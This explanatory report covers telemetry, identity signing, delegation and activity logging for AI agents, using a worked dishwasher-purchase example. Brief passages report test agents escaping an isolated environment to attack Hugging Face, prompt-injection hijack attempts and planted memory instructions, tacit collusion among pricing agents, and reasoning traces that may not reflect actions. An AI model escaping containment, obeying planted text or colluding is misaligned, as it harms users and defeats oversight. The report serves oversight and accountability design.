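# Telemetry for deployed AI agents: what would be recorded, and who would hold the data

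## What is agent telemetry, and who can see what an agent does?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Agent telemetry is data that computers automatically record about an agent's operation while it is in use.

The term telemetry comes from software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project for monitoring software, defines it as the data a system emits about its own behaviour, and sorts that data into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line recording that a server received a request at 13:26. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace follows a single request through every service that handles it. When someone loads a web page, the gateway, the backend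 service and the database each record their own step, and the linked records make up the trace. The links provide context that a log line on its own usually lacks, including where the call came from.

This is routine within one company, but an agent's work often runs through several companies, and each keeps its records separately.

### The parties

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as the degree to which an AI system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can plan a holiday and then book it has a good deal more. Under the paper's definition, a model becomes an agent only when someone adds scaffolding, the software that gives it memory, prompts and access to tools.

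The developer builds the system. One agent can have several developers, because the term covers both the company that trains the model and whoever writes the scaffolding. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users. The developer and deployer may be the same company, or they may be different, as when Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. The user is the person or group that gives the agent its instructions. A tool provider operates an outside service that the agent calls, such as a flight-booking site, and a compute provider supplies and maintains the hardware. Some agents have no deployer in this sense, because users can run downloadable models themselves.

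An agent's inputs are the data it receives from its user, a tool or another agent. Its outputs are what it produces, including text and actions such as a call to a payment service.

### One purchase, seen from each side

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to replace a broken dishwasher for less than £400. The agent searches the user's email for the old receipt to find the model and size. It then asks for a quote from a second agent, which an appliance retailer runs to answer enquiries. The second agent quotes £385, and the shopping agent accepts and pays through the user's bank.

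*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, ranks agents by their role in a payment, from those that only recommend a product to those that handle the whole payment and deal with other agents along the way. The agents discussed here are close to the high end of that scale.

The example is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government. They found that businesses mostly use agents internally or give them narrow, tightly controlled jobs with customers, and rarely connect several agents by design. But they also found that consumers' own agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer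 services, which is how a purchase like this one would begin.

| Party | What it records by default | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of the shopping agent | The instruction, the emails the agent opened, its messages to the retailer, its tool calls and their results | How the retailer's agent arrived at the quote; what other deployers' agents are doing |
| Developer of the model, if a separate company | Requests to the model and the replies | Which requests belong to one purchase; whether the payment went through |
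| Email service | The search and the messages opened | The reason for the search; what the agent did with the receipt |
| Retailer | The enquiry, its own agent's steps, the quote, the order | The user's instruction and price limit; rival quotes |
| Bank | Payee, amount, time, some device and location data | The instruction; perhaps that an agent took part at all |
| Compute provider | The customer's account and its use of hardware | In the ordinary course, what the computation was for |

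The deployer has the widest view, since every input and output of the agent passes through its systems. The rows for the email service and the retailer follow from a rule that Chan and colleagues state for tool providers in general: such a company knows only the outputs that concern its own service. Access is also a different thing from storage. A deployer may decline to keep inputs out of respect for its users' privacy, and some cloud companies sell business customers a promise not to log at all. (Google's version of that promise, at the time of the 2024 paper, still involved keeping logs for 72 hours.)

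The best evidence suggests that a model's developer sees much less of what an agent does than the deployer does, and it comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Anthropic could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same session, so it had to analyse each call in isolation. Each call carries some context, such as the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action. It also suspected that many of the most alarming calls were security tests.

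Anthropic sees far more when it is also the deployer. Claude Code is its own coding agent, so it can follow a session from start to finish. A later Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 such sessions from about 235,000 people, though they all came from this one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

Two accounts of what a bank sees when an agent pays seem at first to conflict. According to *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce*, an article by the consultancy 11:FS, the payment can arrive as an ordinary card transaction, with very little in the message about the agent, the customer who authorised it or the limits on that authority. *The payment infrastructure layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes agents' payments as standing out. A card issuer may check up to 150 pieces of data about a purchase, and an agent using an automated browser looks abnormal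 on several of them because its address belongs to a data centre and there is no typing rhythm or touch on a screen. The issuer then demands a one-time passcode, which the agent cannot receive because it has no phone.

Both can be true, depending on the route the payment takes. The bank doesn't learn in either case that the user said "dishwasher, under £400". Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), suggests that fraud checks may have to consider the user's original instruction, the agent's identity token or its transaction history. At least the instruction starts out with the deployer, so someone would have to pass it on.

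Suppose the dishwasher arrives but nobody installs it, because the retailer's agent used "delivery" to mean delivery to the kerb and the shopping agent took it to include installation. Each company's log accurately records what its own agent did. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases in which different organisations hold the records needed to reconstruct an event and nobody can join them. They propose a shared way to identify agents, and logs in which each participant signs the segment covering its own part.

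### Effects that appear only across many agents

Joining the records would settle the dispute over one dishwasher, but it would help much less with effects that arise from thousands of purchases at once, where each transaction may look fine on its own.

Feedback loops are the easiest to work through, here with invented numbers. Two retailers offer the same dishwasher at £380 and £382, and a large number of shopping agents always buy the cheaper one. The first retailer gets a rush of orders and raises its price by £5, to £385. The agents all switch to the second, which gets its own rush and raises its price to £387. They then return to the first, which goes up to £390, and the next rush takes the second to £392. Both prices have risen by £10, and nobody's costs have changed. Any one agent's log contains a comparison of two prices and a purchase at the lower one. Each retailer knows about its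 own rush but has no record of where the customers came from or went.

Reid and colleagues describe much the same cycle for insurance and energy markets. They compare it to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased about $1 trillion from the value of US shares.

The shopping agent and the retailer's agent may well run on the same model without either company knowing. If that model misreads a certain kind of receipt, hundreds of companies make the same mistake in the same week, and each treats it as a bug in its own system. The model's developer is in the best position to notice, but it sees only its own customers' traffic, mostly as separate requests.

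Malicious instructions can also spread with little notice. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to hijack agents by planting text for them to read. A company whose agent obeyed such text might find one unexpected call in its logs and dismiss it as unimportant.

Pricing agents may collude without exchanging any messages. Each can learn, by watching the others' prices, that undercutting provokes a response and that rivals often follow a price rise. Reid and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets of two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit communication channel. The evidence of coordination is in the correlation between several companies' prices.

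Sub-agents make it hard even to count who is present. A shopping agent might start five copies of itself to collect quotes faster, and the retailer could record five interested customers. Chan and colleagues note that no established method can determine when an agent has created another, which also makes it hard to be sure that stopping the first agent has stopped the work.

There is little evidence of such effects from agents in real use. The petrol stations and the flash crash involved older kinds of algorithm, and the demonstrations of collusion among language-model agents that Reid and colleagues cite come from simulations. The effects might still be rare, or nobody might hold the records that would show them, and at present it is hard to tell which. Reid and colleagues call the second possibility a "population-scale monitoring gap": a deployer can see everything its own agents do, but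 not the wider pattern they belong to.

This is a large part of Chan and colleagues' case for what they call visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They argue that tests before release cannot provide this information, because users and deployers later retrain the systems, connect them to new tools and give them new goals, so two agents built on the same model may behave quite differently. As precedents, they point to employers supervising staff and shareholders relying on audits to monitor managers.

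The same paper raises the main objection. If agents handle most of a person's affairs, a record of the agent amounts to a record of the person, and that record passes through a few companies. For that reason, Chan and colleagues do not urge immediate adoption. They also concede that people harmed by agents may lack the power to act even with complete information. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics of delegation to question whether monitoring would work. A user who delegates a task typically knows less than the agent about how it is going. Monitoring is the usual remedy, but it may not work on systems that act at superhuman speed and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Kolt still wants new infrastructure for visibility.

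### Simulating a population

Researchers can also study effects of this kind with an ecosystem simulation, a computer model of many interacting agents and people that lets them observe what no single agent shows. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which is close to the dishwasher case, agents for consumers and agents for businesses search, negotiate and pay one another in an artificial market. The researchers measure how much the participants gain and how easily sellers can manipulate the buyers' agents. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) applies the approach to competing information services, on the grounds that outcomes there depend on feedback, competition and the order of events.

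In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, language models share a fishery or a pasture. Under neutral instructions, they usually used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Whether real agents would do the same depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them. *Magentic Marketplace* uses synthetic data about consumers and businesses, and Reid and colleagues warn that a company that simulates other parties' agents for a test relies heavily on its own assumptions about how those parties build them. Telemetry could replace some of those assumptions with observations. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest using agents' logs to model how a malfunction spreads through a network.

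### Four proposals, and the records that exist already

Proposals for better records come in four kinds. An agent identifier marks an agent's outputs or requests, so that the bank would know an agent is paying. Stronger forms would also show which agent it is and whom it is paying for. An activity log stores an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes of state, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Usage disclosure tells someone outside the company that runs the agents how much people use them and for what. An incident report is a structured account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or, on wider definitions, nearly did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have the logs of each component involved in the event.

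Real-time monitoring is the automatic checking of an agent's activity as it happens. It overlaps with these but does not have to store or share anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive text message without keeping the chat.

Some telemetry for agents already exists. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing*, the company's tracing of agents is on by default and records the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step, including work that one agent hands to another. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists three commercial products (LangSmith, AgentOps and Langfuse) that trace a language-model application's steps, track its running costs and analyse its behaviour, and criticises Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, for offering nothing comparable. Billing is a reason to keep records, as well as debugging. *Using the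 NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) observes that companies that sell agents' services need records of tasks and running times to send accurate bills. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had OpenAI's own logs to work from.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what form the records take, whether anyone can join them across companies, and who else may see them. The shopping company may well hold a complete trace of the dishwasher purchase up to the point where the agent contacts the retailer, and the retailer a complete trace of the rest, without even a shared reference number to link the two.

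## How would others know which agent they are dealing with?

One remedy for the missing reference number is a mark that the shopping agent attaches to everything it sends. The retailer, the email service and the bank could each keep this mark with their own records. Websites' existing ways of recognising automated visitors are weak. A request to a website usually carries a User-Agent string, a line of text naming the program that sent it, but anyone can copy another program's string, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Some companies publish a list of the internet addresses their bots use, but when the bots run on rented cloud servers, the addresses belong to the cloud company and the list does little to show who is renting them. Access tokens, the codes that a service issues to customers' software, usually identify a user or a device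 and cannot identify the same visitor across several services, according to Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *IDs for AI Systems*.

### What an identifier could carry, and who would see it

Chan and colleagues reduce the design of an agent identifier to three choices: which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is.

The form of the identifier depends on the output. An image can contain a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, though a malicious user may easily remove it. A request to a bank's computers can carry an extra line in its header, the block of labelled information at the top of the message. A designer might mark only important outputs, such as purchases or requests for more than a certain amount of computing power.

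In the dishwasher payment, the bank, the retailer and the operator of the payment interface could all be given access to the identifier. Other agents may need to see it too if anyone is to notice problems that arise between agents.

The least specific identifier shows only that some agent took part. That would be enough for a law that requires bots to disclose themselves, or for a government that wants to count how often agents act in high-risk settings. Identifying one running agent and, through it, the user, developer and deployer is the most specific option, and is far more useful after something goes wrong.

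Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, propose the most specific version, an ID for each "instance" of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's session with the system, though asking a chatbot to regenerate a reply already starts a new one. With these IDs, an investigator could distinguish a hijacked session from other sessions with the same model. The team compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of one particular plane, whereas "Boeing 747" gives only the type.

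An instance's ID could also link to the IDs of any instances it creates. The retailer could then tell that enquiries from the shopping agent's five copies came from one customer. The paper recommends only limited experiments for now, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

### The agent card

An identifier can be a random string. The information attached to it, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card, makes it useful.

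Part of the card would describe the underlying system: how the developer trained it, which components it depends on, how it did in safety evaluations, and what incidents it has had. A bank could use this to refuse agents that don't meet its security standards. Another part would describe the particular instance, including whether a person or another agent started it, which tools it can use, what permissions it has and what goal it is pursuing. The rest would name the people and companies responsible, such as the user, the developers and the compute provider. If a regulator receives complaints about an agent that runs financial scams, and the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

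A full card would often reveal too much. The shopping agent's goal includes the £400 limit, and a retailer that could read it would have little reason to quote £385. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that different parties see different parts of an ID. For example, only government authorities might see the user's identity. The researchers concede that it is difficult to stop anyone who has obtained that identity from passing it on. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, is harder to handle because it may include both private details and a jailbreak, text designed to get round the model's safeguards. A deployer might process the prompt so that outsiders receive only the fact that concerns them.

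The cards that engineers are drafting hold much less. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026; latest version 27 October 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card" for automated visitors to websites. The card has fields for a name, a contact address, the agent's purpose, the number of requests to expect, and whether a user's request or autonomous scanning triggers the agent. It has no field for the model, its version or the user, although others could register new fields later. Nearly all fields are optional. The operator fills in the card, and the draft forbids readers to treat its claims about the bot as verified behaviour.

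*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, and its records are closer to what Chan and colleagues had in mind. Each record should name the base model and version, the human operator and the works the system has contributed to. A journal could ask for the identifier when someone submits a manuscript and store it with the article. Scientific publishing is a much easier setting than commerce, since authors expect to put their names on papers and a journal has weeks to look things up.

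### How a site checks a signed request

According to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a retailer can rely on an agent's ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from the author it names and belongs to the agent presenting it. The retailer also has to trust that author. Existing cryptography can address the first three requirements but not the need for trust.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a partial solution through a working group called Web Bot Auth. The group's main draft is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, and Sandor Major of Google. It relies on pairs of mathematically related long numbers, called keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

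Applied to the shopping agent, the scheme works like this:

1. The deployer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent's software prepares a request to the retailer's website and signs parts of it. At a minimum, the signature covers the retailer's domain name and the address of the directory, together with a start time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
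3. The software sends the request with three extra headers: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the directory.
4. The retailer's server fetches the directory from that address over an encrypted connection. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for every request.
5. The server picks out the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature. The request then counts as verified, as invalid if the check fails, or as unverified if the server could not obtain the key.

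The directory's address identifies the agent, so the deployer can replace its keys regularly and remain recognisable. The retailer's server must record which address each key came from. Otherwise, a rogue operator could publish a key at its own address, wait for the server to store it, and then sign a request that gives a well-known company's address. A server that checked only the key would attribute the request to that company, which could neither detect the fraud nor stop it.

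A verified result shows that someone holding a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The scheme is still a draft, though public implementations exist, including a demonstration server. The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, and expected the group to submit a finished specification for approval by April 2026. The group did not adopt its first official version of the protocol until 1 September 2026, and Guerreiro and colleagues were still citing that version in late October.

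Its scope is also narrower than its name suggests. The IETF charter covers websites that mainly serve people, including visits by AI agents on a user's behalf, but not interfaces for software or between agents. The shopping agent could therefore sign its visits to the retailer's web pages under the standard, but the standard would not cover its negotiation with the retailer's own agent or a payment through the bank's software interface. The charter also leaves out authentication of the end user.

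### Tying the agent to its user

A second kind of credential would have to identify the user and include the user's instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action requires. The user would create a digital authorisation, and the agent would present it to each service. People already do something similar when they allow an app to read their calendar.

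Suppose the user authorises the shopping agent to buy one dishwasher for up to £400 before the end of the week. The agent sends the authorisation to the bank with a payment of £385. The bank can check that its customer issued the authorisation and that the payment is within the limit, which gives it evidence of the user's instruction that it would not otherwise receive. The authorisation also has to name a key that belongs to this agent. If it named a key that the deployer uses for all its customers, any of the deployer's agents could present a copy.

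Delegation gets harder when the agent passes on part of the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent schemes, describes credentials that carry explicit limits and use cryptography to stop anyone further down the chain from widening them. The shopping agent could allow its five copies to ask for quotes but not to pay, and no copy could give itself permission to pay or raise the limit to £500.

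But if the agent did pass on the power to pay, each copy might buy a dishwasher for £385. Every payment would be within the £400 limit, but the user would have spent £1,925 on five dishwashers. To prevent this, something has to keep a running total across all the copies. The review cites a scheme called Bounded Agents that tracks the session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It lists coordinating that shared information as one of the main things such schemes depend on. This seems manageable for five copies in one company's system, but it would be much harder if the copies ran at different companies.

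A related problem is deciding which other agents lose access when a user withdraws permission from one. Suppose the shopping agent and a household budgeting agent both use the same price-comparison agent, and the user dismisses the shopping agent. Under VERA, another scheme in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the comparison agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission still leads to it.

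The review also notes that a language model may select the permissions. It would have to turn "replace the dishwasher for less than £400" into a list of allowed actions, and if it did this badly, the cryptography would enforce the wrong list. Enforcing permissions cryptographically would also not resolve the dispute about delivery and installation, since both agents stayed within their permissions.

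Web Bot Auth does not include delegation. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through a remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. A website can conclude that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

### Copied, shared and disposable identities

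The signature can be copied. The minimum version covers only the retailer's domain, so anyone who sees a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same retailer until the signature expires. It would not work at another retailer. A deployer can narrow the signature to a single page. Covering the body of the message takes a further step, which the draft leaves optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Leaving the body uncovered is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but a serious omission for a purchase, because the body normally contains the order.

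Encryption in transit hides the signature from most outsiders, but some engineers wanted more protection. Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP working group that he and a colleague feared the method might not be enough for this use. They proposed binding each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. The September draft uses only the contents of the request, which makes it simpler for websites to adopt.

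Theft of the private key is worse. The deployer can only remove the matching public key from its directory, and a website that has stored a copy of the directory will keep accepting the stolen key until that copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. The protocol has no way to warn websites sooner. Giving signatures a short life limits their reuse, but a thief who holds the key can make new ones.

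Agents can sometimes legitimately share a key, which is the scheme's biggest difference from IDs for single instances. Under the draft, each provider signs with its own key, so the retailer learns which company's agent has arrived but may not learn which agent it is or which customer it is acting for. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that a provider wants to distinguish. But they also recommend that a key represent a company, role or product, because websites could use a key for one person to track that person.

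They also advise against signing information that would let others correlate activity across different contexts. But an investigator needs some correlation to join the retailer's record to the bank's. A randomly generated identifier for each purchase, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues allow for, looks like a tolerable compromise. The retailer and the bank could use it to match their records of this purchase but not to track the user across other purchases, and only the deployer could connect it to the user.

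An operator can also have as many identities as it likes. The protocol allows it to abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want recognition. A website that limits each identifier to ten requests a minute will slow down an honest company but have little effect on one that registers a new domain every morning. Counting identifiers could underestimate the number of agents, since one company's address may cover a million of them, or overestimate it, since one person may control a hundred addresses.

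Some agents don't identify themselves at all. Meunier and Major state that a website's operator can infer nothing from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and programs are unsigned. Treating unsigned visitors as suspect would therefore flag many ordinary customers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would let agents without IDs continue to use services, perhaps with a cap on their rate of financial transactions. Agents that people run themselves may have no deployer to attach an identifier. For these, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on compute providers, but only for deployments large enough to stand out.

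Even an accurate, correctly signed identity can mislead. If the shopping agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, its requests will still carry a valid signature.

The deployer may also change the model. Suppose it replaces the shopping agent's model overnight with a cheaper one that often misreads receipts. The directory's address stays the same, the signatures still verify, and the Signature Agent Card has no field to show the change. A retailer that had come to trust the agent over six months would be relying on a different system's record. Researchers studying the agent's behaviour over time would see a sudden shift with no apparent cause.

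A version field would help if someone kept it up to date. Chan, Kolt and colleagues envisage incident histories for a specific dated version of a system as well as for the system as a whole. But the retailer would still have to trust the deployer to report the version accurately. Chan and colleagues suggest that unique identifiers may need methods from software attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic evidence of the program it is running. The Web Bot Auth drafts include no such method for models.

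### A registry in law: the AI AGENT Act

Registration could make an identity harder to discard. US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a registry in the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft on 29 June. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

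The bill concerns "custodial user agents", which consumers appoint to shop, post or manage their accounts for them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that large platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the user, through a separate interface. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), reports that the June draft applied this duty to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months. Most appliance retailers would be too small for the duty to apply.

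A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before its agents could use such an interface. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules, and violations could bring civil penalties for each affected user. An independent body could certify that a provider complied with its duties, which include keeping auditable records in real time, and the law would then presume compliance unless someone showed otherwise. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft would let a platform block an agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent. The draft also barred agents from handing their authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, which would be directly relevant to the five copies.

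This would make disposable identities less attractive, at least on the largest platforms. A provider that lost its registration would have to go through the FTC again before returning under a new domain. But CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of software providers. A platform could use it to identify an agent's provider, but would need another way to identify the running agent and whom it served.

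The bill gives much of that job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST would identify open protocols, or develop standards where none exist, for checking an agent's identity, registration status and actions, and for letting users limit and later revoke their consent. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions the IETF as one possible source. Web Bot Auth could meet part of the need for identity checks, but the group's charter excludes the user, and its protocol doesn't support delegation or immediate key revocation, so NIST would have to look elsewhere for those.

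The bill does not cover agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user, which leaves a route for agents that do not identify themselves. The bill also does not specify who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The FTC's rules for certification bodies would presumably determine whether a certificate lapses when a provider changes the underlying model.

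Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced the bill, and Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the incident shows the relevance of registration and authentication standards. The connection seems weak. OpenAI was testing the agents when they escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke in through security flaws, so a registry of consumer products would not have listed them. The case for the registry is stronger for everyday purchases, where a provider has customers to lose and a reason to present its agents honestly.

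According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner proposed a similar bill, the ACCESS Act, in 2019, but it did not pass, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

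## What would an activity log record, and could it be trusted?

The bank can tell from a signed request whose agent is paying, but not what the agent did beforehand. The deployer's activity log records those earlier actions. Deployers can design their logs however they like, so comparing or combining records from different companies is slow.

OpenTelemetry, the open-source monitoring project, is trying to fix this with "semantic conventions" for generative AI, an agreed set of operations to record and names for each field. The conventions extend ordinary software traces to the work of agents.

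### One task, record by record

The basic unit of a trace is a span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Each span has its own ID, the ID of the trace it belongs to, and usually the ID of a parent span, which records the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to the model and recommends naming each span after the operation and the model.

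The dishwasher purchase might produce the following log, with invented values. All eight spans have the same trace ID.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Duration | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | invoke_agent shopping | 14:02:00 | 29 s | Agent's ID and name |
| 02 | 01 | chat model-x | 14:02:00 | 2 s | 2,100 tokens in, 40 out |
| 03 | 01 | execute_tool search_email | 14:02:02 | 1 s | Success |
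| 04 | 01 | chat model-x | 14:02:03 | 3 s | 3,400 tokens in, 90 out |
| 05 | 01 | execute_tool save_memory | 14:02:06 | 1 s | Success |
| 06 | 01 | invoke_agent retailer_enquiries | 14:02:07 | 12 s | Success |
| 07 | 01 | chat model-x | 14:02:19 | 4 s | 4,000 tokens in, 70 out |
| 08 | 01 | execute_tool pay | 14:02:23 | 6 s | Success |

(A token is a piece of text, on average about four characters of English.)

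In span 02 the model reads the user's instruction and requests a search of the mailbox. The agent's software runs the search in span 03 and passes the result to the model, which picks out the dishwasher's size in span 04. The software then saves the size to the agent's memory, notes that the agent can read during later tasks. In span 06 the shopping agent hands over to the retailer's agent and waits 12 seconds for the quote. One more model call leads to the payment.

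OpenTelemetry's list has no separate span for writing to memory, so this log records it as a tool call, under a name the deployer chose. An analyst who wanted every memory write from ten companies would have to find out what each one calls its memory tool. The effects of a memory write are also hard to follow from one trace to another. If the receipt email contained a planted instruction, the agent might save it in span 05 and obey it three weeks later, during a different purchase with a different trace ID. The two traces would look unrelated unless the deployer's software linked them.

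The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reviewed versions 1.37 to 1.41 and found changes to the generative-AI part in every one. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 separated calls to an agent on another system from calls to an agent inside the same program. In May 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status, which means they may change again. They have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes that repository as still in development. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of tools built on version 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default. Old and new field names will therefore both be in use for some time, and anyone combining logs will have to translate between them.

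### How much detail to keep

The table records that the agent searched the mailbox but leaves out what it found. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a set of third-party course notes, explains that software following the conventions should not record the system prompt, the messages sent to the model or the replies unless the deployer opts in. The notes advise deployers who opt in to store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the span. OpenAI's tracing records inputs and outputs by default.

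*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a fuller format. Each record contains a whole session as an ordered list of entries. An entry can be a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of the model's reasoning or a system event such as a change of permissions. The record must also name the model and its provider. If the deployer fills in that field honestly, it would help reveal the overnight change of model that a Signature Agent Card cannot show. However, the time of each entry is optional, and so is the ID that connects a tool's result to the call that produced it. A record could therefore follow the format and still be hard to match against a bank's records.

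Birkholz and colleagues point out that the log's reasoning entries may be missing or unreadable, because some agents don't expose their reasoning and some model providers encrypt it. When it is encrypted, the deployer stores text it cannot read, and an auditor depends on the provider's cooperation. They also warn that the visible reasoning may differ from whatever produced the action.

The storage all this needs depends on whether the log saves repeated text. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software normally sends it the whole conversation again each time. Suppose a task longer than the dishwasher one takes 50 model calls, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. A log that saves every call in full would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, which is about 10 megabytes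 of text. Saving each message only once would reduce that to 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes.

Suppose a deployer runs a million such tasks a day, keeps records for six months, and pays 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage. Each task has about 100 spans, and each span holds a kilobyte of fields.

| What the deployer keeps | Size per task | Total held after six months | Storage bill per month |
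|---|---|---|---|
| Fields only | 0.1 MB | 18 TB | $370 |
| Fields, and each message once | 0.5 MB | 92 TB | $1,800 |
| Fields, and the full input to every call | 10.3 MB | 1,885 TB | $38,000 |

Even the largest bill is small compared with the cost of running the agents. At only ten cents per million input tokens, these tasks would cost $255,000 a day. Making the text searchable or keeping it longer would add to the storage bill, but a company that says it cannot afford to keep its agents' messages is probably storing them inefficiently. Storing less can also make the logs easier to search. Greptime reports that an earlier version of the conventions recorded a separate event for every message, and that long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search them.

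Privacy is the more serious problem. When the shopping agent searches the mailbox for "receipt", the results might include one from a pharmacy. A log with full content keeps a second copy of that receipt in a place the user has probably never heard of. Birkholz and colleagues add that users sometimes paste passwords into prompts by accident, and that the model's reasoning may contain guesses about a person's health or beliefs.

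Leaving out the text reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. Tool names, times and error rates still show a good deal about what someone is doing, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone might infer something about a conversation's content from token counts, even when the content is encrypted. They suggest letting deployers choose which types of entry to record and letting them redact common patterns, presumably including card numbers. This seems sensible, but it would not have settled the dishwasher dispute, which was about what each agent meant by "delivery". The fields alone would show only a successful enquiry and a successful payment.

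### Joining the records of several companies

Span 06 covers 12 seconds in which the retailer's agent read the enquiry, checked its stock and produced a quote. Only the retailer recorded those steps, under a trace ID that its own software generated.

To join the two, the shopping agent has to send its trace ID with the enquiry, and the retailer's software has to use that ID for its own spans. The web standard W3C Trace Context already defines a header that carries the trace ID and the ID of the span making the request. TrueFoundry notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions also cover how to pass this context through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

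Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want to extend this approach across companies. They argue that the existing header could serve as a basis but lacks three things an auditor needs: who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what permission. They call the extended version an audit context. With it, the dishwasher purchase would go roughly as follows:

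1. The user gives the instruction. The deployer's software stores it as an "interaction record" and creates a trace ID.
2. The shopping agent sends its enquiry to the retailer. The audit context travels with it and contains the trace ID, the ID of the preceding record, and a delegation chain that names the user and the agent.
3. The retailer stores an "action record" of the request it received, under the same trace ID.
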